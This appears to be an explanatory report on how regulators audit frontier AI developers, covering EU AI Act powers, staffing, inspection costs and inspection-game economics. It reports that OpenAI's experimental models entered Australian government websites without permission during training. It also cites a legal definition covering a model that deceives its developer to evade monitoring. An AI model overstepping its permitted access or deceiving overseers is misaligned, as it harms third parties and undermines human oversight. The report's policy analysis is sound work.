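# Regulatory audits of frontier AI developers: inspection budgets, third-party reports and inspection effort

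## What is a regulatory audit of a frontier AI developer, and who can order one?

In a regulatory audit, also called an inspection, a public authority checks whether a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, meets its legal duties. The authority may send its own staff or appoint outside experts. Frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Statutes usually identify such companies by the computing power used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue.

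Powers to order inspections of this kind are new. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and fine them, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. Elsewhere, oversight mostly consists of duties to publish and report, voluntary testing, and proposals that are not yet law.

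Regulators also have few people. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work for the whole EU, has about 40 staff on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An office of that size has to choose where to look. Much of its information comes from developers' own notices, complaints from business customers, employees' accounts, researchers' findings and press stories, and most of it is unverified when it arrives. How a regulator with a fixed budget should respond to this information depends first on what the law allows it to do. The evidence on that point consists of legal texts and the first enforcement steps of 2026.

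### Inspections, audits, evaluations and reports

The word "audit" covers several activities that differ in who does the checking and whether the developer can refuse. In an inspection, a public authority does the checking and the developer has a legal duty to cooperate. A private body other than the developer carries out an outside audit, whoever pays for it. For example, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other.

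A model evaluation is narrower than an inspection or an audit. It tests what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models before release, outside firms do it under contract, and a regulator can do it during an inspection. In an information request, the authority demands documents or written answers from the developer. These requests take little effort, but the authority has to rely on the developer's own account.

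An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that something harmful or dangerous has happened. Typical events are those in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get round monitoring. A third-party report is information given to the regulator by anyone other than the developer's management, such as an employee, a customer, a researcher or a journalist. Either kind is an unverified report until the regulator has checked it. The same few inspectors usually have to carry out both report-triggered inspections, which a regulator opens because a report came in, and programmed inspections,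 which follow from a schedule, a random draw or a risk score.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from 20 July 2026, gives the most detailed legal account so far of what an inspector can examine. It covers the application programming interface (API), through which paying customers send prompts to a model and get replies. It also covers source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with it. Inspectors may get as much access as the developer's own employees have.

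An auditor can learn much less with customer access than with employee access, because customers see the model only behind its filters. An auditor with customer access cannot determine whether the model could help someone build a weapon once the filters fail, or what an internal version does when staff let it run on their own systems. Such an auditor can also learn little about security, because whether an intruder could copy the weights depends on the servers and access rights, which cannot be checked by prompting the model.

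Two smaller clauses in the same regulation address ways a developer could formally comply but still obstruct the evaluation. The Commission may set minimum speeds for the access, including latency and throughput, because an evaluation can take a great many queries and a slow connection would hold it up. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a developer that could read the test questions could prepare for the next round.

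The weak point in the EU's rules on evaluating models is that they give the Commission no express power to interview a developer's employees. It has to put its questions to the company and rely on the company's answers. Employees who were present are the best evidence for many of the things a regulator would want to know, such as whether anyone raised an alarm before release and who decided to go ahead. EU law does contain a power to question staff, but it is in a separate provision on AI systems, Article 75a.

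### How much an unchecked report is worth

Three numbers determine how much weight an inspector should give a report. The hit rate is the probability that a violation produces a report. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a report arrives when there is no violation. The base rate is the share of all cases, reported or not, that involve a violation.

In an invented example, a city has 1,000 restaurants, and 50 of them have a serious hygiene problem, so the base rate is 5%. Customers complain about 60% of those 50, which is the hit rate, and that makes 30 complaints. They also complain about 10% of the 950 clean restaurants, perhaps because someone caught a stomach bug elsewhere, which adds 95 complaints. Only 30 of the 125 complaints are right, so an inspector who follows one up finds a real problem 24% of the time.

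If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability of a violation given a report is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With the city's figures, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 0.24.

In the example, a complaint is useful because it raises the chance of finding a problem from 5% to 24%, but about three in four visits prompted by a complaint still turn up nothing. The absence of a complaint is weaker evidence. It lowers the chance of a problem from 5% to 2.3%, since 20 of the 875 restaurants without a complaint have one. A city that inspected only the restaurants people complained about would miss those 20.

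Nobody knows any of the three numbers for AI developers. A city can estimate them because it has a thousand restaurants and years of inspections, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and regulators have barely begun to inspect those companies.

### Firms, models, training runs and claims

The base rate also depends on what one counts, and the company is often the wrong unit. A developer may have several models on the market and others in training, and it makes several separate safety claims about each: that the model refuses to help with nerve agents, that only a short list of employees can access the weights, that somebody monitors the agents staff run internally. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs different evidence. An auditor can test the first by prompting the model, the second by examining the servers and access rights, and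 the third through records or interviews.

Suppose ten developers each make 60 such claims, and three of the 600 claims are false, each at a different company. The base rate is 30% if we count companies and 0.5% if we count claims. An inspector told only that "this company cuts corners" still has 60 places to look, while one told that monitoring was off during a particular training run in March can check that in days. The specific tip may save more inspection effort than it takes to follow up, and the vague one may do the opposite, even if both come from honest and well-informed people.

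The EU's power of evaluation also applies to a particular model, "the general-purpose AI model concerned", rather than to the whole firm. The Act's duties take effect at different times for different models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line, while newer models must comply already. An inspector can therefore hold a company's newer model to the rules today, while an older one that is still in wide use has another year to comply.

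Audits need to cover training runs because harm can begin before a model is released. In 2026, OpenAI's experimental models entered Australian government websites without permission during training, including a portal with Medicare statistics, according to ABC News reporting cited in UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. An inspection regime limited to released models would have had nothing to inspect. The FRONTIER Act tries to close this gap by treating a company as a frontier developer once it has *initiated* the training of a model above the computing threshold, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The EU Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a developer might well dispute how far that definition covers the training of an unreleased model.

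Penalties still fall on the firm, which can be fined a share of its worldwide turnover for a false claim about one model, so even a narrow check can have consequences for the whole firm.

### The European powers, in order

The EU has gone furthest in writing inspection powers for frontier models into law. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models and requires it to delegate the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a developer but cannot bring their own case under these rules. The Act reserves its heavier duties for developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the Union.

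In an official FAQ, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says these will continue and, if anything, intensify now that the formal powers exist. Four articles set out those powers.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can send a request without suspecting a violation. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office, can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own tasks.

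Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model for either of two purposes. The first is to assess compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate risks at Union level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the Board, where the member states are represented.

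The wording of these grounds affects what the regulator can do with a tip. On the compliance ground, it cannot test a model solely because an employee or a researcher has reported a problem. It must first ask questions, and it can test the model only if the answers are inadequate. Dealing with a false report may therefore require no more than sending a letter and reading the reply. The systemic-risk ground is looser. The phrase "in particular" leaves room for evaluations without a panel alert, so a serious enough report could presumably prompt an evaluation, though no court has yet had occasion to decide how serious it must be.

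The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Before an appointment it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, the expert's earlier work for the Commission, and contracts with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous twelve months. The check on contracts may limit the choice of experts, because few people can evaluate a frontier model competently and many of them have worked for the companies that build such models. Perhaps for this reason, the European Commission rules require such contracts to be considered but do not automatically bar experts who have had them. Developers may object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert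 lacks the independence or competence the Act requires.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, but the other requests don't depend on an earlier step. If the developer offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition cases, which often end in a binding promise and no finding of infringement.

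Article 101 caps fines for an intentional or negligent breach at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same cap applies to a developer that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or disregards a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 has no such tier. Article 99(5), which is easy to confuse with Article 101, sets a cap of that size for misleading answers about AI *systems*.

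If the fine were 1% of turnover for refusing an inspection and 3% for the violation it would uncover, a developer hiding a serious violation would do better to refuse. A single ceiling for both fines removes that incentive, at least in principle. The actual fine for a refusal is unknown, since the Commission has to weigh the gravity and duration of each infringement and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

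Christoph describes requests, evaluations and measures as an escalating sequence, and the Commission will probably use them that way, but the July rules allow some departures. The Commission may use all its investigative powers before it opens a formal proceeding. It may also order interim measures before then, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie infringement (one that appears established at first sight). Once the Commission reaches preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for documents or for access to a model restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court, so a small office can keep a case open for a long time with a few well-timed requests.

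### The right to enter

Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to enter a developer's offices. Amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus added that power in July 2026, but it covers AI systems, the products that people use, rather than the models inside them. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets AI Office staff enter business premises, examine and copy books and data, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms and records for as long as necessary for the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

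The power reaches frontier developers because of the systems it covers. The European Commission's text of *Article 75* gives the AI Office sole charge of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and certain regulated products. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model is one such system. An official inspecting the chatbot on site will be close to the people and records behind the model. It is less clear whether the Office may use what it finds there in a case about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of information collected under it to "the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole Act, including its rules on models, so the text seems to lean towards allowing this.

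Reports from outsiders also have a more direct role here. The AI Office can use its Article 75a powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance. When a national authority sends a reasoned request about one of these systems, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. Answering takes staff time even if the suspicion is unfounded. The Office may recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff, from a company that has not complied. It recovers nothing from a company that has complied, so the regulator bears the cost of false alarms.

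The right of entry also applies only to premises in the Union. Several of the most advanced developers are American or Chinese, and a European sales office is unlikely to hold the logs of a training run in Texas. For such companies, the access provisions of Article 92 are likely to matter more than the right of entry, because a developer can grant access to weights and infrastructure from anywhere.

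### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used its Article 91 power to request information within a month of acquiring it. The law-news service Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. The Commission sent two sets of requests, which have little in common apart from their legal basis.

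The safety set covered the security of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, evaluations by independent outsiders, and the monitoring of models after release. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and firms from China. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to run an external evaluation because, Virkkunen said, the models had become increasingly hard to assess, and assessing them takes a high level of expertise and enough time. This guidance moves part of the checking from the AI Office to outside evaluators.

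The second set concerned transparency and copyright. According to Mondaq, the recipients were companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. They were asked, in effect, to explain how they comply with copyright rules and to produce the summary.

The sources disagree about how many companies this involved. Mondaq gives "more than 30" for the copyright requests alone. Borak, citing a Commission spokesman, gives more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia for all the requests. Virkkunen's figures of about 10 and about 20 add up to roughly 30, which fits Borak's account better. Most likely, about ten requests concerned safety and a little over twenty concerned copyright.

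The copyright requests look like the simplest sort of programmed inspection. Anyone can check a company's website for a missing summary, so the Commission could draw up a list without a tip, and with hardly any risk of a false alarm about the missing document itself. The safety requests are harder to classify. The Commission chose the recipients by the capability of their models, which is a crude risk score. But Borak places the requests after several hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the subjects of the questions follow those incidents closely. The incidents probably influenced the questions but not the choice of recipients.

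Information requests are the only formal step reported in press coverage up to 9 October 2026. A report that day by the German news agency dpa, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), described binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, and mentioned no evaluation under Article 92, no formal proceeding and no fine. An evaluation could still be under way, because the July rules do not oblige the Commission to announce one. Two months is also a short time for enforcement. Christoph recalls that after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened its first formal proceeding, against X, within months, but imposed no fine in any of the early cases during the first year.

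A request for information is not an accusation. So far, the public knows only that about ten leading developers have had to answer questions about security and testing. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies has seen the answers, and there is no public record of anyone checking them against the models.

### Other jurisdictions

The main state laws in the United States require developers to give authorities documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not create inspectors or give anyone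 the right to test a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can compel documents and testimony from AI developers, as it can from most other companies. It polices unfair or deceptive conduct, so it could pursue a developer that advertises a safeguard it does not have, but it has no general mandate to assess whether a model is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether a developer handles catastrophic risk adequately. These assessments would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Judging adequacy is harder than checking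 whether a company follows its own framework, because a company can comply fully with a weak one.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. These tests have let public officials examine models in some technical depth, but no statute obliges developers to give the institute access, and they can decline if they dislike the terms.

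Australia may go further. In October 2026 the Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister to recommend that independent experts audit the safety of leading AI companies. The experts would have access to company systems and would have to report risks and incidents to the government. UA.News lists two other proposals. Companies that train frontier models in Australia would have to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to new models. Developers that deploy frontier models there would have to track incidents and report them promptly, by clear deadlines.

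The committee was aware of the OpenAI episode, which shows why a reporting duty alone may not be enough. OpenAI apologised for a delay of several months in identifying the problem and telling the government. A deadline can make a company report a problem sooner once it has noticed it, but an auditor with access to the systems would at least have a chance of finding a problem the company had missed. A company can also avoid the condition about early access by training somewhere else. The committee's final report was due at the end of November 2026, and the government had earlier announced that it aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027.

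| Regime | Who may check | What sets it off | Penalty | Power to check, or papers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models (Articles 91–93 and 101) | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | For papers, no suspicion needed; for a test, insufficient information or a systemic-risk inquiry | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Access to model, code, weights and infrastructure; no right of entry |
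| EU, systems on a developer's own model (Article 75a) | AI Office, with help from national authorities | Own initiative or a complaint; reasonable suspicion to open an investigation | For misleading answers, up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | Entry to premises in the EU, copying of records, questions to staff |
| California, SB 53 | No inspectors; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Incidents and regular risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | Papers only |
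| US Federal Trade Commission, general powers | Agency staff | Suspicion of unfair or deceptive conduct | Courts can enforce its demands | Documents and testimony |
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute staff | Agreement with the developer | None | Testing, on terms the developer accepts |
| Australia, committee proposals | Independent experts | Safety audits; incident reports to a deadline | None in the reported proposals | Access to company systems, if the proposals become law |

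## How much inspection can regulators afford?

Staff time limits how often the European AI Office can use its powers. An inspection needs people who can test a frontier model, examine the servers that hold it and defend their findings against the developer's lawyers. Few people can test such a model well, and AI companies compete to hire them.

### Staff at the EU AI Office

Published counts of the EU AI Office's staff range from about 30 to more than 140, because the office has grown and the counts cover different people. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was arguing for a much larger office, counted around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By September 2025 the total had passed 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026, before the August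 powers took effect, Virkkunen told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

The total overstates the number of possible inspectors. For example, one of the five units listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* deals with research and development in AI and robotics. A more useful count is the 71 people who, just before 2 August 2026, worked in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the second is the safety unit, which has 40-odd people, about 30 work on regulation and compliance. The Commission expects about 40 more positions to open across the two units during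 2027, which would bring them to around 111 people if it fills every post and nobody leaves.

Only these people and any experts they appoint can inspect frontier models for the Union, because national authorities cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models. They also have a lot of other work. Transformer reported in 2025 that the office had well over 100 responsibilities, and the Digital Omnibus has since added supervision of systems that developers build on their own models.

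### Staff and money in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It had over 100 technical staff by March 2026 and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, its parent department. Britain therefore has more technical staff on this work than the AI Office has people in its two supervisory units, although Britain cannot compel a developer to cooperate. The institute also describes itself as a research organisation and gives out more than £15 million in grants, so only part of its budget pays for testing.

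The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

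The comparisons with Britain seem to differ for the same reason. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times the center's funding. These ratios imply British budgets of about $80 million (eight times $10 million) and just under $90 million (almost six times $15 million), so the two sources probably rely on similar figures for the British budget.

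A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the center's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that the center would need closer to $100 million, though FedScoop reports that he thought nobody could yet know the exact figure.

Neither of the two main state laws adds much inspection capacity so far. In California, the relevant expense is the time officials spend reading what developers send them. New York's law has not yet operated for a full year, so its costs can't be measured.

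### How many people would be enough?

Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the AI Act in 2025. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He does not give the calculation behind the 160 figure, so it is hard to say whether it reflects an expected number of inspections or a more general judgement. It is about 50 more than the 111 people the two units may have after 2027, although Pour Demain may be counting different staff.

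*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people carry out audits at regulators in other American industries, divides that number by each industry's revenue, and multiplies the result by $25 billion, its figure for the revenue of the American advanced-AI industry. Aviation, with about 1,800 auditing staff, gives an estimate of 600 to 900 for AI, and medical devices, with about 1,200, gives 100 to 200. The paper concludes that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people.

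That conclusion is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and Stein and colleagues call their own estimate simplistic. For nuclear cybersecurity, the method scales about 40 staff up to 1,250 to 2,000, largely because it divides them by the small market for nuclear cybersecurity products rather than by the revenue of nuclear power plants. It also doubles the number of inspectors whenever AI revenue doubles, even if the same few companies are training the same number of models. Still, a regulator with 71 people for both rule-making and enforcement is at the low end of any of these estimates.

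### Why hiring can bind before money does

The AI Office needs more than a bigger budget to hire more inspectors. In 2025 it was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, while technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer. The Commission's pay scales are too rigid for it to offer much more. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Commission is also under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities.

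The Commission's search for a lead scientific adviser shows how long hiring can take. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in September 2025. By late July 2026, according to Politis, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate had become chief scientific adviser, apparently the same job. A bigger budget would not have filled the post sooner unless the Commission could also have raised the salary or shortened the procedure.

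Britain's institute has grown faster than the AI Office. It can pay more than ordinary civil-service rates, and it hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025. But it started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, so we can't tell how much of its growth came from money and how much from freer hiring.

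Both constraints apply in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the center could use more resources, but also that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government. This would bring in current expertise but somewhat reduce independence, since evaluators on short tours may hope for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Stein and colleagues list that incentive as a threat to a public auditor's independence.

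Authorised posts can also stay empty. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's own use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office does not regulate developers, but it recruits from a similar pool, and its officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Some of the Commission's 40 extra positions may therefore stay unfilled too.

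A headcount also doesn't show which skills are missing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the shortage in Europe is most acute for expertise in AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. An office could have enough lawyers and security specialists and still be unable to check how a developer controls the agents it runs internally.

### What one inspection costs

In early 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated how many people each part of an audit of one model would need, and for how long, if the risks were highly critical. The table adds up their estimates for the steps in each part, assuming five working days a week and 20 a month.

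| Part of the audit | What the auditors do | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Go through procedures, responsibilities and risk management | 25–190 |
| Training data | Check sources, copyright, bias and privacy | 55–190 |
| Security | Attempt break-ins, look for weaknesses and test the response to incidents | 70–180 |
| Automated benchmarks | Run standard sets of test questions | 5–15 |
| Expert adversarial testing | Have specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities for a month | 200–2,000 |

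These are rough expert estimates, not measurements. The ranges for the totals are also too wide, since the steps are unlikely to all come in at their lowest figures or all at their highest. Even so, adversarial testing clearly takes far more effort than the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. A dozen people working for a month would use 240 staff-days.

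The British institute's record allows a crude check. If it tested 30 models in about two and a half years, it averaged 12 a year. A hundred technical staff work about 22,000 days a year, or roughly 1,800 days per model. The true figure must be much lower, because the institute had fewer technical staff for most of that time and many of them do research. This suggests that the top of the range for adversarial testing is more staff time than a public body has so far spent on a typical model.

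An inspection of 200 staff-days costs between $50,000 and $109,000 in wages at the AI Office's advertised salaries, assuming 220 working days a year. If the inspectors earned $1 million a year, as some of their counterparts in industry do, the wages would be about $909,000. Even the American center could afford several inspections' wages at European salaries, if it could find people willing to work for that pay.

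The estimates above cover staff time but not computing, which costs more when evaluators run more tests or longer ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they give a model 500 tasks and run each one ten times. At $4 a run, the computing would cost $20,000. Long agent tasks might cost $100 a run, which would bring the total to $500,000, several times the inspectors' wages. If the developer has to provide access for free, it bears this cost instead of the regulator.

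**Secure access.** Inspectors who handle model weights or tests for weapons knowledge need secure equipment and, in many cases, security clearances. They also have to keep their test questions out of the developer's training data. Much of the cost is in setting up access, so a second inspection at the same company should be cheaper than the first.

Some of a regulator's staff must do legal work, such as drafting the requests, handling objections to the appointed experts and preparing the case if the developer contests the findings. The share of staff this takes up varies widely between regulators. Stein and colleagues reproduce a 2019 comparison of American agencies by Van Loo, in which staff who monitor companies make up 98% of monitors and lawyers combined at the Food and Drug Administration, 53% at the Securities and Exchange Commission and 3% at the Federal Trade Commission. If the AI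 Office's 71 people were divided as they are at the Securities and Exchange Commission, about 38 of them would monitor companies.

Delay to the developer does not appear in the regulator's accounts, but it can be the largest cost of an inspection. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staffer, developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, each week of delay uses up about 6% of it. The commentary gives no company's figures, and developers have an interest in making the loss sound large. The cost also depends on timing, because an inspection that must finish before release can hold up the whole business, whereas one of a model already on sale need not interrupt sales.

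### Who should pay?

Most of the money now comes from general taxation, which keeps the regulator from depending on the companies it inspects but leaves it dependent on politicians. For example, the White House removed CAISSI's new director four days into the job in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A guaranteed income would not have prevented all of this, but a regulator that has to ask for its budget every year is easier to pressure.

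A second option is a fee on every developer above a certain size. The sums are small for the industry. Obernolte's $100 million would have been 0.4% of the $25 billion in American revenue that Stein and colleagues used for 2024, and would be a smaller share today. They recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

The regulator can also charge companies for inspecting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills licence holders for the hours its staff spend on inspections and reviews, and it collects annual fees that cover most of the rest of its budget. This shows that fees can fund technically demanding regulation in an industry with few companies.

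The usual objection to fee funding is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it, a problem known as capture. The risk is especially high in frontier AI because so few companies would pay the fees. Stein and colleagues base their calculations on an assumed market of six developers, in which the two largest have 25% each. In that market, a regulator that charged fees in proportion to revenue would lose a quarter of its fee income if one of those two left the country. The nuclear example doesn't show how serious this problem is, because there is no otherwise identical commission funded only by taxes to compare it with.

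The design of the fee matters more than the fact that companies pay it. If the law fixes the fee in advance and a company owes it whatever the inspectors find, the company has little to bargain with. Charging by the hour is riskier because it rewards the regulator for long inspections. The EU's cost-recovery rule for AI systems charges only companies that have not complied, so it rewards the regulator for finding a violation.

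### A budget of 1,000 days

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator has 1,000 staff-days a year for inspections and each inspection takes 200 staff-days. It can then carry out five inspections a year. Nine people would provide roughly 1,000 days if each worked 220 days a year and spent half of them on inspections. By the estimates in the table, 200 days would cover a thorough security audit or a small round of adversarial testing, but probably not both.

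A regulator with *S* staff who each work *d* days a year and spend a share *u* of their time on inspections can carry out *Sdu* / *c* inspections a year, where *c* is the number of staff-days each one takes. The AI Office's 71 people work about 15,600 days a year. If they spent a quarter of that time on inspections, they could do 19 a year at 200 staff-days each, but fewer than two at 2,000. The 40 extra posts would raise those numbers by 56% at most. The depth of each inspection can change them tenfold, which is a larger effect than that of any hiring plan the Commission has announced.

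Small overruns also have a large effect when a regulator can do so few inspections. If each inspection in the 1,000-day example took 240 days, the regulator could finish only four, with 40 days left over. A single court case could use up the time for another inspection, and the hours staff spend sorting reports come out of the same budget.

A regulator that carries out five inspections a year across ten developers visits each one every two years on average. A developer can train and release several models in that time, so inspectors would never examine most of them.

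## How should a regulator divide a fixed inspection budget?

A regulator that can afford five inspections a year across ten developers must choose which developers to inspect before any report arrives, and they will react to its choice. Developers have less reason to keep expensive safeguards running if they expect no visit, while the regulator has less reason to pay for visits if it expects every developer to comply. Economists study this problem with inspection games, small mathematical models in which each side picks its best action given what it expects the other to do. Most of what follows comes from such models, because no AI regulator has yet inspected enough developers to test them. The main exception is a British data-protection programme that covered eleven developers.

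### The basic inspection game

In the simplest version, one developer chooses whether to comply or commit a violation, such as switching off the monitoring of agents that its staff run internally. At the same time, one regulator chooses whether to inspect. A violation is worth *b* to the developer (*b* no longer means the base rate). If the regulator inspects, it finds any violation, and the developer pays a penalty *F* for it, where *F* > *b*. An inspection costs the regulator *c* and, if there is a violation, averts a loss *L*, where *L* > *c*.

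If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, so the inspections find nothing and the regulator stops paying for them. The developer then breaks the rules, and the regulator starts inspecting again. Because no pair of fixed choices is stable, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own) is one in which both sides act unpredictably.

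If the regulator inspects with probability *p*, the developer gains *b* − *pF* on average from a violation and zero from compliance, so it is indifferent when *p* = *b*/*F*. If the developer violates with probability *v*, an inspection averts an average loss of *vL* and costs *c*, so the regulator is indifferent when *v* = *c*/*L*. Each side's rate depends on the other side's costs and benefits, because the other side would settle on one action unless it were indifferent.

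If a violation gains the developer 30 and the penalty is 100, then *b*/*F* is 0.3 and the regulator inspects 30% of the time. If an inspection costs 20 and averts a loss of 100, then *c*/*L* is 0.2 and the developer commits a violation 20% of the time. Ten such developers would average three inspections and two violations a year. On average, the regulator would detect 0.6 of those violations and miss the other 1.4.

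The 20% figure comes from assuming that the loss is only five times the cost of an inspection. If an inspection cost €1 million and averted €1 billion in damage, the predicted violation rate would be 0.1%. But *L* is the loss as the regulator experiences it. Officials who would get little blame for a disaster, or who expect to have changed jobs by then, may act as if *L* were much smaller than the damage to the public.

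### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

If the legislature doubles the penalty to 200, the inspection rate falls to 30/200, or 15%, while the violation rate stays at 20%. If violations fell below 20%, the average inspection would cost more than the harm it averted, and the regulator would cut inspections until violating became profitable again. The regulator carries out half as many inspections but also finds half as many violations, so it is no better off.

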